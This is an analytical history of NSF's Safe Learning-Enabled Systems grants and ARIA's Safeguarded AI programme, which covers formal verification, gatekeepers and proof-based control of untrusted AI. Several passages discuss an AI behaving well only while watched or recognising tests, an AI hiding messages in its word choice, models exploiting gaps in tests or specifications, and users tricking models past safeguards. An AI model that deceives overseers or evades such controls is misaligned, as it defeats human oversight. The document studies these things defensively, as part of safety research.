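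Much of the discussion was about the credibility that NSF funding could bring. One commenter argued that the field's status with government and universities mattered more than the money, because an NSF grant marks a subject as a legitimate line of inquiry. People working on policy could then cite research that officials already had some reason to trust. But the commenter was unsure how this would turn out, and warned that getting entangled with traditional science and its bad incentives might do harm. A supporter of the campaign agreed that legitimacy would be one of its biggest benefits.

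A commenter called Larks doubted that the credential would go to the right work. At least four groups of private donors were already struggling to find enough good applicants. They also made decisions quickly, while NSF took more than six months, so Larks thought the best safety researchers would have little reason to apply to NSF. Larks expected most of the grants to go to academics in neighbouring fields who could relabel their existing research as "safety". Larks also considered the sums small, and thought private donors could match even 2 percent of NSF's annual budget, or $170 million, if there were enough good proposals.

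Murphy replied that the glut of private money might not last. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saw no substantial chance of it ending within a few years. Ten months later, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its charitable fund, which had become a large backer of AI safety, closed.

Habryka's main objection was that government money would distort the research. He had talked to several people in the community who had taken it, and he thought they all regretted it. He named none of them, so others could not check whether the money had changed their work or only wasted their time. He also thought agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields, and gave nanotechnology as an example. But the managers of the federal nanotechnology programme had never adopted Drexler's aim, so the example supports the narrower worry that a large funder can attach a field's name to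 different work.

He also worried that prestige itself could do harm, even if every grant went to excellent work, because respectable research on the dangers of advanced AI might convince governments that the technology was worth racing for. He found it plausible that publishing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a mistake.

Other participants feared a flood of papers that missed the point, which would undermine the credibility the campaign was after. One worried more about dangerous research, and compared it to federally funded experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Another raised the possibility of lock-in, where universities that adopted the current way of understanding the problem might be slow to accept a better one that someone outside developed a year later. A supporter answered that more money would probably speed up the research at least a little. The supporter thought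 the community exaggerated the bad incentives in universities and undervalued having many more intelligent people working on the problem.

Murphy suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, because most alignment researchers thought it useful and it was concrete enough to be hard to dilute. Within two years, researchers were using "mechanistic" for almost any interpretability work, so a narrow label would probably not have protected the topic for long.

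### A workshop but no grants

NSF did pay for a workshop under the same programme, though it isn't known whether the campaign's replies influenced that decision. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) held the workshop, on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, at Berkeley in October 2022. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, NSF would read the resulting research plan and one from a related workshop on ethics, then decide whether to fund a programme of up to $40 million over three years.

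The organisers were open about their interest in advanced AI. Russell's opening talk was on keeping AI systems safe "even as they become far more capable". Participants also discussed whether anyone could build human-level AI from parts with well-defined meanings, and what it would take to secure the world's computers so that unsafe systems could not run on them. NSF gave the workshop $93,856 and said the topic had a lot of potential and had rarely been explored by engineers and computer scientists. NSF's description of the event also covered social media algorithms, robots that work with people, and fair access.

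Pazzani and Raschid's *C-Accel Track Recommendation*, from the ethics workshop, recommended a separate 2023 track on the ethical design of AI. Neither group got a track. On 3 March, NSF (2023) announced that the new topics would be fair access to water, chemical sensors, and designs inspired by living things, without saying why it had passed over the others. Four days earlier, it had opened the programme that came out of the private negotiation, which may have made another AI safety programme look unnecessary.

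### What the call asked for

NSF planned to award $10 million a year for two years under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). A "learning-enabled system" is any system that includes machine learning. Universities and non-profit laboratories could apply for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned $20 million and listed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Hendrycks said this support was essential to creating the programme.

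Open Philanthropy had little say over which proposals won grants. Its staff could observe the reviewing and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but NSF chose the reviewers and made the decisions. Any influence Open Philanthropy had on the research would therefore come mainly through the wording of the call. In 2015, by contrast, one of its advisers had sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel and argued for particular proposals.

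Parts of that wording are close to safety researchers' concerns. The call covers systems that withstand rare, extreme events and ways to monitor those systems for anomalous behaviour, both of which were on Hendrycks's 2021 list of problems. It also mentions reverse-engineering trained models to find behaviour that testing would miss. The failures to prevent include "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair summary of the paperclip problem. Large general-purpose models are within the call's scope, but it does not mention superintelligence or AI that deceives its overseers.

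The most demanding requirement was that every proposal set out, in plain language, what *end-to-end* safety would mean for its system. This means safety of the whole system in use, as opposed to the accuracy of one component. Take a delivery robot that detects pedestrians with a trained neural network. An applicant would have to do roughly the following:

1. Describe the network and why the robot needs it.
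2. State the property precisely, for instance that the robot will hit a pedestrian on fewer than one trip in a million, and explain why it matters.
3. List the assumptions, such as daylight and pedestrians who don't run.
4. Provide a method for establishing how far the property holds.
5. Test the method in simulation, on a prototype, and on an actual system, which could be a small one.

Showing that the network recognises 99 percent of pedestrians would not be enough, because the robot might still brake too late. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section, and the larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

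The call allowed for the possibility that a learned component could not be verified for all possible inputs, and it accepted careful testing under realistic but pessimistic conditions instead of mathematical proof. The requirement still suited control theorists much better than people studying chatbots, because control theorists already began with a set of safe states.

NSF also ruled out proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Hendrycks said this excluded research with high capabilities externalities, the side effects he had a rule that safety researchers should avoid. A reader correctly pointed out that the clause was narrower, because it concerned how a project would improve safety, while Hendrycks's rule concerned what else the research would make possible. The clause would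 exclude a better object detector that happened to reduce crashes, but allow a tool for inspecting a model's internal workings even if engineers used it mostly to build more capable models. It still kept out the kind of work that *Safetywashing* would criticise a year later.

The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which Hendrycks's 2021 list had included under robustness. NSF may have excluded this research because it already had a separate programme for security. As a result, the call had no obvious place for work on AI systems that act against their makers, which Russell and colleagues had treated as a long-term security problem.

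### The 11 projects

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October, a total of $10.9 million for 11 projects. That is almost $1 million each, more than five times the average in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. The table sorts the projects by the kind of system named in NSF's short summaries. Projects count as general if NSF named only a learning method or learning systems in general.

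| Universities | Proposed work | System studied |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles | Robots and vehicles |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assess and verify the safety of autonomous systems | Robots and vehicles |
| Princeton | Monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when needed | Robots and vehicles |
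| Virginia | Find rare situations in which self-driving software fails, then fix it | Robots and vehicles |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Keep power systems safe during rare events | Power systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning that predicts the range of possible outcomes as well as the average | General methods |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise safety guarantees | General methods |
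| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balance risk against the need to gather data in unknown surroundings | General methods |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike anything seen in training | General methods |
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT | Generative models |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce safety limits on AI that generates sequences | Generative models |

Four projects are about robots and vehicles, one is about power systems, two are about generative models, and four develop general methods. The Illinois and Nebraska summaries mention only "autonomous" systems, but longer descriptions support counting both projects under robots and vehicles. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* mentions self-driving vehicles, robotics and industrial automation, and an article by Tucker for the University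 of Illinois lists transport and space exploration among the areas the Illinois project could affect.

The two Pennsylvania projects are harder to classify. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that both involve members of the university's robotics laboratory. Moving them to the robots and vehicles category would raise its count to six and leave two general projects. Either way, only two of the 11 awards were for work on generative models, although ChatGPT had come out six months before the first deadline.

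None of the summaries mentions human-level or self-improving AI, whereas 13 of the 37 projects in 2015 did. The closest is the title of the Harvard project, which refers to a theory of generative AI safety "near and long term". The comparison with 2015 is a little unfair, because NSF's summaries are only a sentence or two long and its call had not asked about such systems. It is more surprising that no summary mentions interpretability, since the call had invited work on it and Hendrycks had pointed out that it was in scope. Wisconsin's project does match another of his priorities, anomaly detection.

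A second round of grants followed in 2024. One, to Purdue, runs from October 2024 to September 2027. Another combines two kinds of reinforcement learning: model-based, in which a system learns how its surroundings respond and plans ahead, and model-free, in which it learns directly which actions bring reward. Its abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a whole sentence from NSF's call, changing only "high-stakes" to "complex". Applicants often echo a funder's language, and the research may still be exactly what NSF wanted. But the opening lines of the abstracts are a poor basis for judging the programme, because they partly repeat the call.

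### Two accounts of the programme's origin

Hendrycks attributes the programme to a year of negotiation and Open Philanthropy's money. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI*, from a February 2025 meeting of the grantees, instead says that the need for safety in robots and other autonomous systems "was the catalyst". It names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation whose giving Open Philanthropy advised, as partners, but does not mention advanced AI as the reason for their interest.

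NSF staff and the academics they funded also had an interest of their own. In September 2022, during the negotiation, NSF held an online workshop on safety and trust in AI-enabled systems. The workshop's agenda, CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, gave particular attention to formal methods. The Pentagon's research agency had been using the phrase "learning-enabled" since at least 2017, in a programme on cyber-physical systems (machines run by software). Pavithra Prabhakar, one of the four NSF officials responsible for the new call, studies how to verify such systems.

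Michael Littman, who headed NSF's division for intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that NSF wanted software that is safe when first deployed and "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data. The interview's analogy was to bridges and aeroplanes, where engineers plan for materials that wear out. Its example of a failure was a face-recognition system trained mostly on white faces. A person worried about loss of control could also want software that stays safe as it learns, but would have a different failure in mind.

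The two accounts are compatible if the programme existed in 2023 because of Hendrycks and Open Philanthropy, and NSF's existing community then shaped what it became. The call contains language from both sides. The workshop report describes the programme more narrowly. It says that both rounds selected research on "autonomous systems that incorporate learning algorithms", while the call had also named healthcare, criminal justice, finance and general-purpose models. The report's description fits the awards better than the call's does, and it was written after most of the money had gone to people who work on such systems.

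### Judging the awards against the call

As Larks had predicted, the grants went to academics in related fields, mostly control theory, cyber-physical systems and formal methods. Several were clearly continuing their existing work. Sharon Li of Wisconsin had published on detecting unfamiliar data since 2017. The Illinois project's design is called "Data-enabled Simplex", after a method from the 1990s in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when something goes wrong.

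But Larks had also expected these academics to reword their research to fit the call, and most of them hardly needed to. The call used their vocabulary and asked for the kinds of results their fields recognise, so "relabelling" describes most of the awards poorly. A control theorist who proposed to keep a robot within safe limits, for example, was offering NSF what it had asked for in the field's usual terms.

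Agenda drift doesn't fit well either, because the call never gave grantees the aim of controlling very capable future systems. That aim was part of Open Philanthropy's reason for giving the money, but it was missing from the call NSF published. Open Philanthropy presumably read the text and thought the trade-off worthwhile. It described the purpose of its grant as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems, and the awards match that description. They serve its larger purpose only if methods for cars and power grids carry over to far more capable systems, and the call did not require applicants to argue that they would.

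The mix of awards differs from what a reader of the call might have expected, because nothing in the text favoured robots over language models or reinforcement learning over interpretability. The end-to-end requirement and the habits of the reviewers, whom NSF chose for their expertise in the applicants' fields, probably explain much of the mix. Going by Myers's results on targeted grants, most applicants were also probably already working close to the topic. If Open Philanthropy wanted more work on large models, it could have asked for a share of the awards to be reserved for that work.

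The effect of the money is harder to determine. NSF might have funded some of the same people through its ordinary programmes, in which case Open Philanthropy's $5 million mainly enlarged an existing line of research. The awards were larger than those of 2015, so they could at least pay for students for several years. Comparing winners with rejected applicants, as was done in Sweden, would help to show what the funding added, and NSF has the records to do this.

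Supporters got part of the credential they wanted. When the first awards were announced, NSF's director said the agency considered safety "paramount" to the responsible expansion of AI. Grantees had to acknowledge Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their papers, so those names appeared in journals that few people in the safety community read. But the recognition was for research on safe learning-enabled systems, and a policy advocate could not honestly cite it as official endorsement of worries about extinction.

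### What the grantees did next

The 2025 workshop suggests the research was moving towards the systems that worried the campaigners. Because most grantees shared a background, the organisers also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing. *Science of Safe AI* groups the definitions of safety discussed there by whether they concern the state of a system, its adversaries or its users. One of the four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defences, the subject NSF had excluded two years earlier. Its members were interested in language models that operate software, groups of AI agents, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. They also hoped interpretability would lead to better defences, though they noted that some studies were still limited to toy examples.

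Within two years of the call, the researchers it funded were debating what safety meant and asking other disciplines for help. This counts against the fear that public money would lock the field into its first definition of the problem. The grants were probably not the main reason for this shift, since language models had by then become the main focus of AI generally.

The adversaries considered at the workshop were people, however, such as users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or attackers who tamper with its training data. Its research questions did not include how to tell whether a capable model is only pretending to be safe. The list of about 80 participants includes nobody from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, or non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Some participants had worked on problems from the safety literature, including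 Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, whose proposal for safe chatbots had appeared the year before. Otherwise, the community that had debated whether to seek NSF funding was largely absent from this meeting of grant recipients.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "archived". The call had planned only two years of awards, so the label does not necessarily mean that the programme was cancelled. The workshop report argues for another research programme that would combine formal methods with machine-learning theory, large-model development and the study of how people use AI.

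## Formal methods and the British Safeguarded AI programme, from 2023

Open Philanthropy helped pay for the American programme but had little say in who won its grants. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, put someone worried about advanced AI in charge of a whole programme. David Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, which ARIA backed with £59 million. He planned to use formal methods, the field that MIRI had briefly approached with its work on theorem provers.

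### What a proof about a program establishes

Suppose the important line in a cash machine's software is this:

if amount ≤ balance, set balance to balance − amount

Suppose a bank wants an account balance never to fall below zero. A tester could try a million withdrawals and still miss the one that takes the balance below zero, but a proof covers every withdrawal, provided the balance starts at zero or more.

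1. If the amount is no more than the balance, the new balance is balance − amount, which is at least zero.
2. If the amount is more than the balance, the code does nothing, so the balance is still at least zero.

There is no third case, so the property holds for every amount. Proofs about real software have thousands of such steps, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each one.

If a customer withdraws −£100, the code subtracts it, because −100 is less than the balance, and the account gains £100. The proof is still correct. The mistake is in the specification, which requires that the balance not go below zero but doesn't require that a withdrawal not increase it. A machine that refused every withdrawal would also meet the specification.

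The proof also assumes that two cash machines never change the same balance at the same moment, and that the hardware works. Attackers look for assumptions like these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that hackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

### Demanding proofs from an AI nobody trusts

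No machine can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes. It may find proofs too long for any person to follow, but a simple checker can still confirm them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) concluded that people could safely use an untrusted AI's work if the AI had to prove that the work followed their rules. They called this the only path to controllable AGI.

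Tegmark and Omohundro built on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the code. They wanted to extend this to physical machines. Chips would run only programs with the right proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without one. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and release a virus, the design software, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones could each stop them.

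They thought that most of the programs people finally ran would be ordinary code, because neural networks looked too messy to verify. A network would discover a method, and other tools would turn it into code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example using addition, a convenient choice because everyone agrees on the right answer. A tool extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add. Researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those missing from the training data.

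Tegmark and Omohundro proposed starting with rules that are much easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. To show how badly people protect important systems, they mention that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof would not have helped with that, because eight zeros were the valid credentials and even a perfectly verified lock would have opened for anyone who typed them.

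*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published the next year, is more cautious and has a wider range of supporters. Its 17 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, as well as specialists in verification such as Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley and Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Four of them had realised how similar their ideas were at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. They define *guaranteed safe AI* by three parts:

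- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

A verifier doesn't have to provide absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is level 1, a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for a person to check is level 10. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much it has left unchecked.

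Most of the engineering agendas had left out Bostrom's warning about a machine that behaves well only while people can stop it. Dalrymple and colleagues use this warning to argue for their approach. Tests can't easily rule out such a machine, because it might recognise the test, but a proof about what a system will do is just as valid if the system is trying to deceive someone.

### Screening a DNA order

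One of their eight examples is an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. They describe it in a few lines, but Nora Ammann, another co-author, worked out a more concrete version in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The specification in the original example requires the system to reject any sequence that someone could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and to accept useful ones. Ammann's version narrows this to whether a virus with a given sequence could infect a human.

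The world model then has to describe how viruses get into cells. It lists every protein that the sequence codes for and every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it describes how the two would interact within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius.

The verifier goes through the pairs and approves the order if it can show that no viral protein would help the virus enter a cell. Otherwise it rejects the order, even if the sequence is harmless.

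This model leaves out nearly everything about the human body. Ammann argues that it can still support a guarantee if it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps much else. Let R be the set of things that could really happen and M the set that the model allows. Then the argument is:

If R ⊆ M, and nothing in M is harmful, then nothing in R is harmful.

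A vague model can therefore be safer than a precise one. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is more likely to be right than a prediction that it will be 43.7. But the vaguer the model, the more harmless things the verifier will reject. Ammann accepts that this screening test would block some useful gene therapies, since many of them also have to get into cells.

The narrower specification also has gaps. A toxin can kill without infecting anyone, and a virus can destroy crops without entering a human cell. The verifier could be right about every pair of proteins and still approve a dangerous order, much as the cash machine pays a customer who withdraws −£100. Covering the original specification would take a separate model for every way a sequence might do harm.

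### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The best-known criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson compares AI safety to the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about parachutes, dust or faulty transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. He thinks proofs will be similarly limited in AI safety, because they apply to symbols and the worst dangers involve the physical world.

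On DNA screening, Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a good enough simulation would need detailed measurements of a body as its starting point, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain had taken Google years.

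Ammann answers that an exact prediction would need all this but a safe limit would not. Showing that a virus can't get into a patient's cells doesn't require knowing how often the patient will cough. This is a good reply in principle, and a reader of Dickson's post made a similar one, noting that Dalrymple and colleagues had mentioned synthesisers that can't make *certain* pathogens. But the reply depends on R ⊆ M, a claim about biology that nobody can prove and that biologists would have to support with experiments.

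Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure at each step is one in a thousand, the chance of completing a thousand steps without a failure is about 37 percent. A power-grid controller that acts every four seconds would take a thousand steps in just over an hour. Yudkowsky had used the same arithmetic to argue against relying on tests. A proof removes the risk that the AI breaks the rules, but the risk that the world model is wrong still accumulates with each step.

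Ammann's remedies are to verify only short periods at a time and to add a monitor, so that a simpler backup controller takes over if the grid stops behaving as the model predicts. This could work well for a power grid, where an error may show up before it does much damage, but it would be far less useful for a pathogen that a laboratory has already made and released.

Other critics have doubted that safety can be specified at all. Thomas Dietterich, who won one of the 2015 grants, objected that a proof of safety in an open world would need a perfect account of what the system does not know. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they can't say how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the listener, and "harm" itself has disputed borderline cases. They suggest that the specification might rely on a neural network that has learned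 what people mean by such words. The guarantee would then be only as good as the network. The learned barrier functions that control theorists tried on language models had the same weakness.

They also argue that anyone trying to make AI safe has to assume something about the world, and that a world model at least states these assumptions where others can check them. That is a real advantage, but they are less convincing when they argue that if an AI can reliably plan a catastrophe, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The AI's model might be one that no human can read, and an attacker needs to predict only one route to disaster, while a safety proof has to cover them all.

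The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised the older objection that a proof based on today's physics might fail when physicists revise their theories. This is probably the least serious problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current theories are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid the AI from creating other conditions.

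A more practical difficulty is verifying that the synthesiser in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or secret additions. Ammann would use cryptography and special hardware to link the two. Dickson expected that checking would require continual inspections, and that AI companies would refuse them.

Ammann defends the approach partly by limiting it to subjects that scientists already understand well and that don't depend on the choices of particular people. This includes power grids and supply chains but excludes chatbots. The approach is also meant for AI that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, perhaps because it can exploit human psychology. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann plans to avoid needing one by isolating the AI. If the AI can give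 an answer only when it is provably the only correct one, and otherwise gives none, it can't hide a message in its choice of words. The commenter had anticipated this and asked what share of economically valuable work could be done under such restrictions.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) took a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He liked formal verification, and Dalrymple and colleagues had thanked him for feedback on their paper, but he thought many papers claimed too much for it. His view seems fair. A more limited case for formal verification survives most of Dickson's objections, but it is no longer the "only path" that Tegmark and Omohundro had promised.

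### ARIA's plan of 2024

ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose a goal and change course. It launched Safeguarded AI in April 2024, and The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) reported that ARIA wanted AI to meet standards like those of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The British programme was more open than the American one about its concern with advanced AI. Its founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), quotes a statement by AI researchers and company leaders that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also discusses defending humanity against "rogue AIs". ARIA had already given Dalrymple the budget, so he did not have to persuade a sceptical discipline first.

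The plan was to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would verify that another AI's actions were safe before letting it act. The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning laboratory would train AI to write in that language and to produce controllers that a verifier could approve. Industry teams would then try the system on real problems.

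Dalrymple gave an example of the kind of specification he had in mind. For a person *v*, it says roughly this:

P(some *v* is harmed if the AI acts, but not if it does nothing) < 0.0001

The formula sensibly doesn't count accidents against the AI if they would have happened anyway. But it would also pass a power-grid controller that stands by during a storm and allows a blackout it could have prevented, because it counts only harm beyond what people would have suffered if the controller had done nothing. A separate specification of what the controller is supposed to achieve would have to rule this out.

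Dalrymple's greatest hope was that countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. They might do so if they came to believe that the research would take less than 15 years and that AI used in this way would provide more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI. In a revised version of the thesis later that year, Dalrymple (2024) put the current beliefs at 30 years and 3 percent, and thought a successful programme could change them to 13 years and 6 percent. These were illustrative numbers for a simple game-theoretic model, not measurements.

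The revision also relaxed the standard of proof. The laboratory could now use some verifiers at level 7 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one level below the minimum for a strong guarantee. Such a verifier would check every possible case if it ran for ever, but when it stops, it gives no measure of how much remains unchecked.

### The £18 million award

Most of the first work went to mathematicians, many of them from category theory, an abstract field that studies how structures fit together. In June 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning laboratory, on which it intended to spend £18 million. Its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), described a secure facility that would contain powerful AI and produce narrower, provably safe applications. Companies and universities could not run the laboratory directly, because ARIA doubted they could meet its standards of security and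 governance. Applicants had to set up or join a British non-profit, find at least £3.6 million elsewhere, and submit a proposal of up to 50 pages by 1 October.

ARIA cancelled the award before choosing anyone. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that each new leading model over the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the laboratory was supposed to develop would probably soon arrive without it. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

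ARIA was sensible to consider what would have happened anyway, which funders seldom do so late in a competition. But the decision was hard on the applicants, since ARIA had already paid several teams to spend months preparing full proposals.

ARIA then replaced a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems with one for cybersecurity. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a different reason for this change: AI had advanced so fast that it had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" ("dual-use" means suitable for both good and harmful purposes). This reason undermined the original idea more than the first did. A gatekeeper reduces the danger from powerful AI if people can't reach that AI any other way, but if anyone can use a similar system through an ordinary chat window, the gatekeeper protects only the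 people who choose to use it.

Dalrymple suggested starting with a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have their own wires, but many now send messages over the internet, where AI is helping more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 2010s, was an encouraging precedent. Its researchers put verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, into real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. The proofs required a lot of human labour, which AI might now reduce.

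Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Her appointment may have made the new direction easier to adopt, though nothing in the interview suggests that she chose it. By May 2026 Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as its director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser.

### The two theses compared

In May 2026 ARIA published version 2 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*.

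| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that a gatekeeper can be a "viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many valuable uses of AI | Help verification catch up with the software and designs that AI produces, and so make society more resilient |
| Main users | Experts in subjects such as energy or epidemics, who need not be mathematicians | Fleets of AI agents, with small teams of people to direct and check them |
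| First applications | For example, power grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
| Measure of success | Beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, where full use would be worth billions of pounds | Verified systems that people can compare with existing ones, an open-source toolkit that others build on, and new ideas of what is achievable |

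Ammann still wants applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and billions over time. But the 2024 thesis set a test that the programme could clearly fail, which was whether a controller outperformed existing operations. The new measures are easier to meet in part, so the programme could end in 2027 with a good toolkit and a few verified components, and its managers could reasonably call it a success.

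The change of aim matters more. In 2024 the main proofs were to be about how an AI agent behaves in the world, but most of the first proofs under the new plan will be about things that AI makes. Ammann hopes to return to controllers for physical systems, and the mathematical part of the programme has barely changed. Its goal is still a language that can handle many kinds of model and uncertainty, and can express whether an AI does more harm than doing nothing would.

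The programme also now relies more on AI developed elsewhere. The gatekeeper was supposed to let people get useful work out of AI whether or not it was aligned. Ammann doesn't want people to trust AI agents blindly either, but says how much the agents can contribute will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

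Secrecy has become less important too. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning laboratory to keep its methods secret because they could also help people misuse AI. The plan no longer includes that laboratory, and its £18 million has gone to the open-source tools. Dalrymple expected AI companies to welcome the tools as a source of difficult training tasks, since a model can't pass a proof checker by exploiting a gap in a set of tests. A model could still exploit a gap in the specification, though. Training models to reason better would also count against the project under Hendrycks's rule about capabilities.

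### An announced change

ARIA redirected the programme deliberately. It cancelled the award and the funding round openly, gave reasons, and published the old thesis alongside the new one. In the new thesis, it also acknowledged the political reason that the November interview had left out: "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". That consensus had been Dalrymple's greatest hope.

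The change was also less abrupt than it appears in the table. The 2024 thesis proposed two ways to reduce the danger from advanced AI: persuading the world to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, and making society better able to withstand AI that nobody controlled. ARIA dropped the first, at least for now, and kept the second. Secure power grids and water systems would help against rogue AI as well as human hackers, so the work still has a plausible connection to the original concern.

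Some of ARIA's descriptions make the programme seem more consistent than it was. When it announced the new director, it said that the core mission, "building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI", remained the same. But in 2024 the toolkit had been a means of building gatekeepers, so ARIA had redefined the mission as the work it was still doing.

ARIA has also changed how it presents the programme. In 2024 it introduced the programme as the start of "a new era for AI safety", and later placed it in a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI. By December 2026, the programme page listed it under Trust Everything, Everywhere. On that page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. As with the American grants, a verification specialist could apply without any interest in advanced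 AI.

The new direction also suits formal methods, a field with decades of success with operating systems and compilers but almost none with guarantees about the physical effects of advanced AI. Dickson had predicted in 2024 that formal verification would remain useful mainly for software. ARIA ended up close to that position for other reasons, and did not report that anyone had tried and failed to model a power grid well enough. By cancelling the next round for physical systems, it postponed a test that might have settled the argument. It let the teams it had already funded finish, including one that interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains.

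### When an AI writes the proof

ARIA's new plan depends on AI making proofs much less work to produce. People have used theorem provers to verify cryptographic software, compilers and operating systems, but even experts find the work slow and easy to get wrong.

An engineer at Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was surprisingly good at this work. It completed many complex proof steps without help, but the engineer still had to act as its "project manager".

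Suppose Claude proves that a library of reusable code can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Memory errors occur when a program reads or writes in the wrong part of memory, and attackers often exploit them. The proof would not cover larger inputs or show that the library gives the right answers.

It also would not guarantee anything about Claude. A library is a fixed list of instructions, each with a defined effect, and experts can state exactly what "no memory errors" means. Claude is a network of learned numbers that talks to millions of people about almost anything. Verifying it in the same way would require specifying good behaviour in an open conversation and modelling how people will respond. Critics of guaranteed safe AI said nobody could do either, and Ammann agreed about chatbots.

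Because the checker examines only the proof, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it was honest. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped to use this. But a program proven to have no memory errors could still send its user's passwords to a stranger. If an AI writes the code, the proof and the specification, a person still has to read the specification and notice what it fails to forbid. Ammann's thesis makes this a priority, and part of the programme is for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

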